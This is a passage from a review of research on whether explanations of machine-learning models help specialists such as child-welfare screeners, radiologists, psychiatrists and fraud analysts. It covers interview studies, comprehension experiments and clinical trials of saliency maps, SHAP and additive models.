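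Other features were in a form that the algorithm could use but people found confusing. The developers had entered a child's age once as a number and again as a series of yes-or-no features, such as whether the child was under one. Suppose "under one" adds 3 to a baby's score while the numerical age subtracts 1. Listed separately, the two entries seem to contradict each other. Zytek and colleagues merged them into a single entry for age, which in this example would add 2. They also replaced entries such as "child has siblings: false" with plain statements, and avoided the term "positive contribution" because a positive number in this model means higher risk. Screeners already spoke of "risk factors" and "protective factors", so the tool used those terms instead.

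Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, report similar trouble in five fields where they had built models or explanation tools. They conclude that a model is only as interpretable as its features. Of the 106 papers they reviewed that mention interpretable features, 49 claimed to produce them, but only 18 of those 49 concretely defined what an interpretable feature is.

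No single level of detail suits every profession. Teachers of online courses preferred broad concepts, such as "participation", which combined several records of students' work. However, six clinicians trying to predict complications after heart surgery found some features that summarised a signal over time harder to interpret than the original signal. For instance, a patient's average blood pressure during an operation would not show whether the pressure had dropped suddenly or stayed low throughout.

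The vocabulary problem is more severe with medical images, because a saliency map contains no words. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect a group of muscle diseases in magnetic resonance scans. They combined two neural networks, one for the whole image and one for local detail, partly to produce better saliency maps. Seven radiologists with experience of these diseases then marked the relevant areas and commented on the maps. The combined model predicted better than either network alone, but its maps were still not anatomically precise or clinically useful enough. On one type of scan, diseased muscle, blood vessels and joint fluid all look bright. If a map covers all three, a radiologist cannot tell which the model responded to.

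Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also warn against judging a map only by how well it matches an expert's markings. If the model relied on a blood vessel, a faithful map should highlight the vessel, even though a radiologist would call the map wrong. The radiologists may therefore be complaining about faults in the maps, the model or both.

### Correlations that look like causes

Child-welfare screeners also wanted to know what could change about a child's situation to reduce the risk. Sibyl has a page where they can alter up to four features and see the new score, but this does not answer their question because the model learned correlations. For example, some of its features record whether a family receives food aid. If the score falls when a screener switches food aid off, that does not mean ending the aid would make the child safer, because families that receive aid may differ from other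 families in many other ways.

This is a problem for Weld and Bansal's definition of intelligibility, which relies on this kind of what-if question. A screener could correctly predict every change in the score and still be wrong about the child. Similarly, a sedative might lower Mrs Hale's predicted risk by slowing her breathing, while making her condition worse.

The screeners themselves warned that people might take the page as advice about what to do. Zytek and colleagues report that explanations of this kind made participants more likely to interpret the model causally. They base this on observation, give no count, and call for further studies to measure the effect. The screeners still thought the page could help supervisors review decisions afterwards.

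### Facts the model never received

An explanation can list only information the model has. The county's model works from records such as ages, past referrals and involvement with the courts. Screeners also read a written account of the report, in which a teacher might describe a child's bruises and how the mother reacted when asked about them. When Zytek and colleagues asked screeners why they had trusted a prediction more or less, three of the answers mentioned an important fact that the model had not used. One screener wrote that the case was a matter for the police, not for child protection.

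The list of features omits any fact the model lacks, so the reader has to notice the gap and may then not know how much to adjust the score. The screeners tended to disregard a score that conflicted with their own judgement, but once a team looked at a family's history again because the score was unexpectedly high.

To protect privacy, Zytek and colleagues combined real written accounts with artificially generated values for the model's features, which weakens this part of the study. Two screeners complained that the account and the tool's information did not match, and the artificial data may have caused some of those mismatches.

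Specialists also need to know where the information came from. In another project that Zytek and colleagues describe, six experts monitored signals from satellites using a model that flagged unusual periods. A program had filled gaps in the data with estimates, and the experts needed the display to mark the estimated values.

### What experts do but cannot state

Some expert knowledge is hard to turn into a feature. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) distinguishes "know-what", knowledge that people can write down, from "know-how", the skill they build through practice. A radiologist's diagnosis is know-what. Her know-how includes noticing when an image is not good enough and knowing which earlier scan to look at and when to ask a colleague.

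Lebovitz and colleagues spent 11 months at a large American hospital, observing 31 meetings and holding 22 interviews, while 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, decided whether to adopt five AI tools. The tools' developers had reported impressive results. One tool, which estimates a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray, had an AUC of 0.989. Another, which looks for breast cancer in mammograms, had an AUC of 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than the radiologists'. But all five tools disappointed the managers when the hospital ran its own trials. One manager complained that a tool for outlining brain tumours "takes half the scalp with it".

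To find the reason, the managers examined the labels, the answers that developers treat as correct when they train and test a model. They learned that the experts had read the mammograms without the patients' earlier images, to make the comparison with the AI fair. Radiologists would regard this as malpractice in their ordinary work. Lebovitz and colleagues call these readings labels, but they also list biopsy results as the labels for this tool. If the biopsies were the labels, the restriction would have affected the radiologists' scores more than the tool's training, and the tool's lead of 0.11 would be partly due to making the radiologists work without images they normally use.

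The managers then began to doubt the labels their own hospital had produced. When they examined a senior colleague's outline of a brain tumour, they found patchy areas and disagreed about where the edges should be. Several standards exist for drawing these edges, and each gives a different result. Radiologists also disagree about skeletal age, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. Experts can handle such doubt by ordering another type of scan, discussing the case or waiting to see how the patient's condition develops. The label records only the final answer, so a model trained on such labels receives no information about the doubt or how the radiologist dealt with it. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model could not include them.

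The study does not prove that missing know-how caused the poor results. The developers of the brain tumour tool used cleaner images than a hospital normally produces, and the developers of the skeletal age tool may have followed different standards. In most of its trials, the hospital treated the opinions of one or two local radiologists as the correct answers, so the doubts about labels apply to the trials too.

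The managers also did not insist that a tool reach its conclusions the way they did. They decided to continue with three of the five, including the one for brain tumours, because one manager thought almost anything would improve on their current method. They also kept a tool that moves urgent chest X-rays to the front of the queue. Radiologists would still examine every image, so a false alarm would do little harm.

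### From a risk to a decision

One team of child-welfare screeners said they did not know enough about what the score meant to use it. The score predicts removal from home in the next two years, while the screeners have to decide whether to open an investigation now. A child whose family is already under investigation might have a high score but not need a second investigation. Listing the features behind the score does not explain how the prediction should affect the screeners' decision.

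The most useful explanation for computer security analysts was the raw data. Some malicious programs generate long lists of web addresses and try them in turn until they reach one that the attacker has registered. Zytek and colleagues describe a model that detects this behaviour from features such as the number of failed requests and how random the addresses look. Both features are sensible, but an analyst who receives an alert has to check the particular addresses that a computer tried to reach, which are in the logs but not in the features. The designers therefore had to trace each feature back to the right lines of the log.

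*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) similarly concludes that an explanation matters little if it does not affect what a doctor does next. The researchers interviewed ten doctors at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They asked the intensive care doctors to imagine an alarm that predicts cardiac arrest within minutes, and the emergency doctors to imagine a program that ranks arriving patients by urgency. For example, highlighting a patient's age is pointless if patients of every age would get the same treatment, however much age influenced the prediction. An alert is equally useless for a patient who is already on the way to surgery.

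The time available also affects what a doctor can act on. Some of the doctors wanted to see similar past patients to learn what treatment they had received and how the treatment had turned out. However, they did not find such comparisons appealing in intensive care or an emergency, because there is no time to study them. Child-welfare screeners objected to similar cases because their profession discourages them from basing a decision on a past case that merely looks alike, since this can lead to bias.

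### What the system is for

The complaints so far concern explanations of single predictions, but specialists also want to know about the system as a whole. For *Hello AI*, Winter and Wilcox (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know what the network was designed to do and where it was likely to fail.

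The Toronto doctors had similar wishes. Tonekaboni and colleagues report that the doctors would accept a less accurate model if they understood why it performed poorly. They wanted to know, for instance, if it had not used part of a patient's history. They also wanted to know how certain each prediction was, and some suggested that the system should alert staff only when it was very certain, because staff already receive too many alarms.

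A feature attribution cannot provide this information. Suppose Mrs Hale has chronic lung disease, and the hospital trained its intensive care model on very few patients with that condition. The list of contributions to her 35 per cent would look much the same as any other patient's, and it would not show that the model is unreliable for people like her. Her doctor could learn this from a single sentence in the instructions.

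Written instructions are a fairly simple remedy. In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) developed training materials for pathologists to read before using an AI assistant. They report that the materials affected how the pathologists worked with it.

The child-welfare screeners showed almost no interest in how their model worked, which seems to contradict these findings. They never listed the page about its most important features as helpful for deciding a case, though they said it could be useful for training. The pathologists were learning about a new assistant, whereas the screeners had a few minutes to make a decision about a particular child. People may want general information before they start using a system and information about the case once they are using it.

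### Which explanations clinicians prefer

Researchers can also use interviews and questionnaires to compare formats. Screeners marked Sibyl's list of risk and protective factors as helpful in 92 per cent of 73 case reviews, but marked the page for trying out changes as helpful in only 16 per cent.

*CHiRPE*, by Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), is the most direct recent attempt to put explanations into clinicians' own terms. Its model reads transcripts of interviews with young people and predicts whether they are at high risk of psychosis. Standard SHAP explanations give each word a number, but psychiatrists think in terms of symptoms, and a single word out of context reveals little about them. Fong and colleagues therefore divided each transcript into 15 groups of symptoms, such as ideas of guilt, and used a language model to summarise each part. A second model classified the summaries.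 The explanations showed how much each group of symptoms had contributed to the prediction, or described the most influential passages in a few sentences.

Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants rated how interpretable they found each format, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with words coloured by influence | 2.50 |
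| Bar chart of symptom groups | 3.71 |
| One short narrative | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |
| The most influential sentence | 4.25 |
| Bar chart of symptom groups with one narrative | 4.32 |

The formats based on written text did about equally well, and all did far better than the charts of single words. Using the familiar vocabulary did not make the predictions less accurate. One version of the classifier was about 84 per cent accurate on whole transcripts, which is hardly better than labelling everybody as high-risk, since about 84 per cent of the sample was. Dividing the transcripts by symptom raised its accuracy to 92 per cent.

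The ratings are weaker evidence for the explanations themselves. A language model wrote the narratives, and a well-written summary of what a patient said may earn a high rating even if it misrepresents why the classifier reached its conclusion. Fong and colleagues did not test for this. It is a concern because, in the experiments with empty explanations and with photographs of meals, people's ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped them.

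Specialists' trust in a prediction may also have little to do with the explanation. The most common reason the child-welfare screeners gave for trusting a prediction was that the score agreed with their own judgement. If they liked a tool for this reason, they would favour it most in the cases where they least needed help. Zytek and colleagues could not measure whether the screeners made better decisions, because the artificial records had no real outcomes. The Toronto doctors were describing what they would want from tools they had never used.

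Interviews are much better evidence that an explanation has failed than that a clearer one would improve decisions. If a trained screener cannot make sense of a feature, the explanation has failed for her, whatever the effect on her decisions. To test for that improvement, researchers have to compare what specialists do with and without the clearer explanation. Fong and colleagues plan to try out their system at the 24 clinics that supplied the transcripts, where they could make that comparison.

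## Experiments on understanding: can people predict a model they can see?

Researchers can measure how well people understand a model by showing it to them and asking questions that have right answers. One such question, based on Weld and Bansal's definition of intelligibility, is how the output would change if one input were different.

### Following a calculation

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested this with 1,000 online workers and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had really tried. Each person saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. The tree was shown as a diagram, and the other two models as worksheets that led people through the arithmetic one multiplication at a time. For each model, people worked out the yes-or-no answer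 for one set of inputs, then the new answer after one input changed slightly. For the second answer, they could look back at their earlier calculations but had no blank worksheet.

The inputs came from artificial data and had names such as "a" and "b". This avoids a problem with testing doctors, who can often predict a good model's answers by judging the patient themselves. The small change altered the correct answer half the time, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

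| Share of 930 people who were right about | The original input | The changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

On the changed input, people did no better than chance with the neural network, once Slack and colleagues allowed for the number of statistical tests they had run. People did better than chance with the decision tree and the logistic regression, which fits the common view that these models are readable and neural networks are not. But the readable models had at most five features, and more than half of the people still got at least one of the two logistic regression questions wrong.

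Weld and Bansal expected people to find what-if questions easier than running a whole model, but here the questions were no easier. The comparison is a little unfair to Weld and Bansal, because people had to say whether the model's answer would change, not just whether its score would rise or fall.

Weld and Bansal also reasoned that anyone who can run a model can answer what-if questions by running it twice. In practice, this often seems to fail. Of the 592 people who worked out the logistic regression's first answer correctly, only 425, or 72 per cent, were also right about the changed input, compared with 83 per cent for the tree and 61 per cent for the neural network. Many people may have followed the worksheet without understanding what its steps did. For example, the last step of the logistic regression put the total into a formula, and the answer was yes if the result was above 0.5.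 That happens exactly when the total is above zero, so anyone who understood the model could have skipped the formula.

The tree's advantage may come partly from its presentation, since only the tree had a diagram. The advantage also depends on size. In one tree, some inputs reach an answer after five questions and others after ten, and people made more mistakes as the number of steps grew. Slack and colleagues found no clear trend like this for the other two models, perhaps because these varied less in size. With the neural network, some people also needed more than half an hour to work out a single answer.

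### Judging the size of a change

A yes-or-no question does not test whether people can tell how much the output will change. Judging the size of the change is hard with a logistic regression because its weights, like the terms of the pneumonia model, are in log-odds.

In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues tested whether professionals can cope with this. They analysed answers from 36 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JPMorgan. Each question gave the weights of two small models with two features, a set of inputs and the resulting probabilities. Participants had to say whether a change in one feature would raise or lower each model's output. They then chose the size of the change from four options between 0.05 and 0.3, or answered "don't know".

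Each pair of models consisted of a logistic regression and a linearised version of it, in which a weight is the amount that one unit of the feature adds to the probability. Participants predicted the direction of the change almost equally well for both. They usually got the size right with the linearised version but seldom with the logistic regression, for which their most common answer was "don't know". The gap in success rates was probably between 23 and 50 percentage points.

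Nobody told the participants what kind of models these were, so the experiment shows how people read weights without an explanation. They might have done better if they had known that a conversion was necessary. A doctor who has never heard of log-odds would not know that either.

To linearise a model, Dervovic and colleagues replace the S-shaped curve that turns a total into a probability with a straight line:

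probability = ½ + total / 5.2, cut off at 0 and 1

On several sets of financial data, this made almost no difference to how well the models ranked cases. However, the cut-off changes every risk below about 7 per cent to zero and every risk above about 93 per cent to 100 per cent, which would be a serious loss in medicine. In the earlier pneumonia example, the model would give the younger asthmatic a risk of zero with or without the asthma term.

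### Doctors reading curves

The best evidence that specialists can read a transparent model comes from University Hospital Münster in Germany. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) trained a GA²M on records from a Boston hospital to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours. They recruited 12 doctors from the Münster hospital's department of anaesthesia and intensive care. After a ten-minute video, the doctors studied eight of the model's 68 terms, shown as four curves and four coloured grids. Half of these terms agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it.

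The doctors read values off the displays correctly 91 per cent of the time. Hegselmann and colleagues considered this a weak test and relied more on yes-or-no statements about what each display showed. One statement was that patients breathing 35 times a minute had a lower risk than those breathing 30 times. Of the doctors' 360 answers to these statements, 83 per cent were correct. The medical specialists scored 89 per cent and the doctors still in training 78 per cent.

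The doctors scored 83 per cent, about what they would get if they knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest, since guessing alone would score 50 per cent. That is respectable after a ten-minute video, but less reassuring given that they typically rated their own understanding as "certain", the second-highest point on a seven-point scale.

Hegselmann and colleagues conclude, mainly from the doctors' comments, that a GA²M's readability depends on how simple its curves are. Several doctors complained about curves that jumped up and down with small changes in a feature, and about grids with faint colours and no clear borders. The scores do not show the same pattern, since the doctors judged statements about grids roughly as well as statements about curves, and did about as well when a display contradicted medical knowledge as when it did not. With so few doctors and displays, the study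 could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The doctors also decided whether each term should stay in the model, which is the kind of correction Weld and Bansal want people to be able to make. They hardly agreed, scoring 0.01 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Some doctors kept most of the terms and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only those that matched what they knew. They might have agreed more if they had seen how many patients each part of a curve was based on, but Hegselmann and colleagues left this out to keep the task simple. If a hospital asked one doctor to correct such a model, the result could depend heavily on which doctor it chose.

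Shortening the model so that doctors could review it lowered its AUC from 0.872, with all 714 available features, to 0.850, with 34. The full version had performed about as well as the best neural network on this task. The study had no comparison group using another kind of model, and Hegselmann and colleagues did not test whether the doctors' choices made the predictions any better or safer. The study is good evidence that doctors can understand most of what a curve shows, but it does not show whether they would treat patients better as a result.

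### Reading more than a display contains

Some mistakes are possible only because people can see the model. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared readable models with black boxes on public policy problems and did not find the readable ones easier to explain. They suggest that extra information about a model may confuse people. Sokol and Vogt cite this study for one such mistake, which is to treat the feature a decision tree tests first as the most important.

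A small invented decision tree illustrates the mistake. It first splits patients by whether they breathe more than 25 times a minute. For those who do, it recommends intensive care if their blood oxygen is below 93 per cent, and for the others, if it is below 91 per cent. Breathing rate changes the recommendation only for patients whose oxygen reading is 91 or 92.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of over-reading systematically in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They showed 200 British adults, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, four displays of a model that predicts the risk of a chronic disease from seven features. The model was a decision tree for about half of the participants and a logistic regression for the rest. One display was the model itself, as a tree diagram or an equation. The others were a bar chart of each feature's importance,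 a plot of how the prediction varied with two of the features, and a counterfactual.

For each display, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The display contained enough information to show whether only one of them was true or false. For example, the bar chart showed that glucose was the most important feature, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise or lower the risk. The plot showed the effect of only two features, so participants could not tell from it whether those two mattered more than the other five.

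When the display gave enough information to judge a statement, 85 per cent of people answered correctly using the plot and 68 per cent using the bar chart, but only 53 per cent using the counterfactual and 50 per cent using the model itself. When the display did not give enough information, at most 39 per cent recognised this, whichever display they saw, and choosing at random among the three answers would have scored 33 per cent. People understood the plot and the bar chart best, but these were also among the displays from which they most often drew unsupported conclusions. People who did well on statements the display could settle were not significantly better at recognising those it could not.

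People who gave a wrong answer about something the display left out were on average more confident than those who realised they could not tell. Xuan and colleagues used only simple models and displays that described them accurately, so unfaithful explanations cannot have caused these errors. Some people may have been reluctant to answer "cannot infer" in a test, but a doctor in a hurry might make the same error. If blood pressure has a long bar on an importance chart, she may assume that high blood pressure raises the risk, when the model may have learned that low blood pressure does.

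### Data scientists and their own tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Some used an additive model and its curves, and the rest used a more complicated model with SHAP explanations. The researchers had planted common faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. This made predicted income jump at exactly 38.

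Only four of the 11 showed suspicion of the spike. On average, the data scientists noticed between two and three of the six problems, even though any expression of doubt counted as noticing. They still rated their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7. One wrote of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

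Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and tools, and asked what the axes of each display represented. Depending on the display, 2 to 6 per cent accurately described the axis that shows a feature's contribution, and about half did not understand it at all. Many thought it showed the model's prediction or the person's actual income group. The standard was strict, since repeating the axis label did not count as accurate, and some respondents may have known more than they wrote. Even so, these users clearly understood less from the displays than the designers had intended.

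In the survey, people who had the readable additive model answered more questions about the displays correctly than people who had SHAP, and they found the task less demanding. The two groups saw different models, but the models were almost equally accurate.

Kaur and colleagues showed half of the respondents displays with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. This group was rightly less confident that the model was reasonable, but was just as confident in the explanations as the other respondents and just as willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all respondents thought the model was ready to deploy. Respondents with more experience of machine learning read the displays more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy it.

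Experience does not necessarily make people better at reading explanations. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists who used SHAP to explore the Titanic's passenger records. The experts began with ideas about what the data might show and consulted SHAP only where it was relevant to those ideas. The novices went through all the plots and let them guide the exploration. On ten questions about the data and model afterwards, the novices got 81 per cent right and the experts 74 per cent. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the gap to the novices' more thorough reading, but with groups this small it could easily be due to chance.

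The novices were more likely to rely too much on SHAP, while the experts examined it critically but could be rigid in their approach. All the participants were between 21 and 30, so even the experts were fairly early in their careers. Their expertise was in data science, which a radiologist or a social worker usually lacks. A specialist in another field may read a SHAP plot as naively as a novice while holding firm views about what it should show.

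Naqvi and colleagues also had to abandon their first round of recruitment because most of the people who had scored well on a screening test knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. This problem affects any recent study of what people understand. An online experiment without interviews might have counted the AI's answers as human understanding.

### Understanding a model and correcting it

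*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model's output also use the model better. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression that used either two features or eight. Some could see the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions for almost all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

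In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments. They then saw 12 new ones and, for each, guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately, while those who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worse than people who saw no weights.

Being better at predicting the model did not help participants use it better. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done best to copy its estimates. But people with the visible two-feature model did not follow it more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model, and their own estimates were not meaningfully better. A high score for predicting a model is therefore poor evidence that someone will make better decisions with it.

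The last two apartments were included to test whether people would notice a bad prediction. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to those of an ordinary American town, had the same result. For the other apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, there was no clear difference between the two groups in how closely they followed the model.

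In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the harm from visibility disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the harm. The weights might have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. Or people who could predict the model well might have fixed on the inflated price when they guessed its prediction, and then adjusted too little.

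The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step. People who could see the weights still corrected the model less, so fixing on their own guess cannot be the whole explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also showed some people a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the warning corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. This supports the idea that the weights had drawn attention away from the apartment.

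The participants were lay people working with one simple model, and an estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment without a warning. The two-feature model may also have seemed crude, because participants could see six other facts about each apartment that it ignored. But specialists could plausibly be distracted too. A doctor studying the curve for Mrs Hale's breathing rate has less attention for the note that she had just walked back from the bathroom.

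The visible weights did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who designed the traps by reading them and could see at once that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They had time to look for faults, whereas the participants were trying to price an apartment. The researchers suggest hiding a model's weights until a user asks for them, and having people make their own estimate first. For a hospital, this might mean asking doctors to examine the curves before the model goes into use, and warning the doctor at the bedside when a patient is unusual.

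## Experiments on decisions: do explanations make specialists more accurate?

Seeing a model's weights did not help lay people estimate apartment prices, but it might help specialists, who know things that could expose a bad prediction. To find out, researchers have to compare three conditions. Mrs Hale's doctor, for example, could decide about intensive care on her own, with the model's figure of 35 per cent, or with that figure and an explanation of it. The effect of the explanation is the difference in accuracy between the last two conditions, since any difference between the first two comes from the prediction alone.

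Some studies do not test how specialists perform with a model's prediction but no explanation. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, six radiologists made diagnoses from 500 written reports of brain scans, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a language model's diagnosis and its reasoning. This design cannot separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the diagnosis. Reviewers can also confuse the effects of explanations and predictions. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, review 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They list a rise in neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent among the positive effects on decisions, although they acknowledge elsewhere in the review that most of the rise came from the prediction.

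A good trial also has to include wrong advice. Suppose a doctor is right for 80 per cent of patients and a model is right for 90 per cent. An explanation that merely persuaded her to copy the model would raise her accuracy to 90 per cent, but she would repeat all its mistakes. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the advice was correct in every case, so persuasion alone could have produced the improvement claimed in its title.

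### Coloured maps and named features

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues report a trial with 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, most of them still in training. The neurosurgeons had to tell from a brain scan whether a tumour was a glioblastoma, the highest grade of glioma, or a glioma of a lower grade. They judged each of 25 scans in all three conditions, first on their own, then with the model's answer, and then with a saliency map as well. They could change their answer at each step. Jin and colleagues had compared 16 ways of producing such maps and chosen the one most faithful to the model.

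The surgeons were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the prediction and 88.5 per cent with the map as well. The improvement from adding the prediction was statistically significant (P = 0.002), but the further improvement from adding the map was not (P = 0.35). The P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The model alone was right on about 88 per cent of the scans, so there was no sign of complementary performance, in which a person and a model do better together than either does alone.

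Jin and colleagues' counts of individual decisions show what happened when the model was wrong.

| Surgeons' correct answers | Alone | With the prediction | With the prediction and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (670 decisions) | 576 (86%) | 612 (91%) | 616 (92%) |
| Model wrong (89 decisions) | 50 (56%) | 42 (47%) | 43 (48%) |

The surgeons lost eight correct answers because of wrong predictions and regained a net of one after seeing the maps. Overall, they changed only 13 of their 759 answers after seeing a map, and nine of those changes were for the better.

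Jin and colleagues blame the maps for giving no reasons and describing no clinical features. A red patch over the tumour shows that the model used that area, which a surgeon probably assumed already. The study's design may also have reduced the maps' effect, because the surgeons had already answered twice about the same scan before seeing a map and may have been reluctant to change their answer again. Two-thirds of the surgeons asked for an explanation in fewer than 30 per cent of cases, though they were more likely to ask when they disagreed with the model.

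An explanation in a doctor's own terms did somewhat better. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues trained a network to recognise the visual characteristics dermatologists use to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The screen showed which characteristic the network was most confident about and where it appeared. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with only the network's diagnosis and later with its explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and moles, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent (P = 0.013).

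The gain is small, less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the explanations second, on images they had already diagnosed, so practice or closer attention could account for some of the improvement. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely because studies suggest that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen. In the 753 pairs of decisions analysed with eye tracking, the dermatologists also agreed with the network slightly more often with the explanations (658 times) than without them (644 times). Some of the gain may therefore come from following the network more often rather than from judging it better.

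The network may also not have based its diagnosis on the characteristic it names. Chanda and colleagues gave it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the characteristics, so it could in principle reach the diagnosis from something else in the image. A dermatologist can check that the characteristic is there, but not that the network relied on it.

An earlier version of the tool listed every characteristic the network had detected, including the doubtful ones, and did not significantly improve the dermatologists' accuracy. That network was also less accurate, and the dermatologists had more to do, such as rating their trust in each answer, so the comparison suggests but does not prove that a shorter explanation is better.

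### When the advice is wrong

Because real models make few mistakes, some researchers invent the advice to control how often it is wrong. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 2021) asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient, giving the best choices 1, fair ones 0.5 and the worst 0. Each clinician treated five patients without advice and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. Four of the 12 recommendations were bad.

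The recommendations came with either no explanation or one of three kinds. The first was a placebo, which said only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. The second listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model. The third gave prescribing rules written by two experts, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

| Average score | Right advice | Wrong advice |
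|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without advice, the clinicians scored 0.357. Right advice did not significantly improve this score, but wrong advice significantly lowered it, to 0.299 on average. Clinicians scored lowest, at 0.262, when wrong advice came with the four facts, and this was significantly below their score without advice. The fair comparison for judging the effect of the facts is wrong advice with no explanation, which scored 0.298. The differences among the four versions were not significant, so these results do not show that the facts did harm.

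The clinicians made little use of the advice, whatever came with it. Taking the first recommendation every time would have scored 0.667. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those who were not familiar with it at all. Because the clinicians relied on the advice so little, the trial was a weak test of whether explanations improve that reliance.

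Studies of diagnosis from images have had similar results. In a randomised survey published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and co-authors gave clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models. The predictions made the clinicians less accurate, and adding image explanations did not undo the harm. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty explanation method did not cause this result. In another trial, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer using progressively more detailed explanations, and became less accurate than they had been with the simplest display.

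Doctors may not pay more attention to an explanation when they most need it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), doctors in a mock intensive care unit assessed six simulated patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and drugs to support blood pressure for the next hour. An AI gave them recommendations with explanations, and some of the recommendations were unsafe. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations of unsafe advice than to those of safe advice.

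Chanda and colleagues' dermatologists, by contrast, looked harder when they disagreed with the network. Their eyes stopped about 23 times per image when they disagreed and 17 times when they agreed. Disagreement itself may prompt the careful look. If so, an explanation gives little protection against a network's mistake that seems plausible at first sight.

Ud Din and colleagues found that only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of the six reported a benefit, and both used displays designed for that purpose. In one, ten clinicians saw the evidence for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of an overlay, and their accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent.

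A study of fraud detection came closer to ordinary work. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) summarises the study, which the two carried out with Kasun Amarasinghe and others at Feedzai, a financial technology company. Professional fraud analysts approved or declined real online purchases from the past, and the researchers knew which had been fraudulent. The analysts saw the details of each purchase and the model's score, with or without a feature attribution. None of the three attribution methods tested (LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter) improved the analysts' decisions over the score alone.

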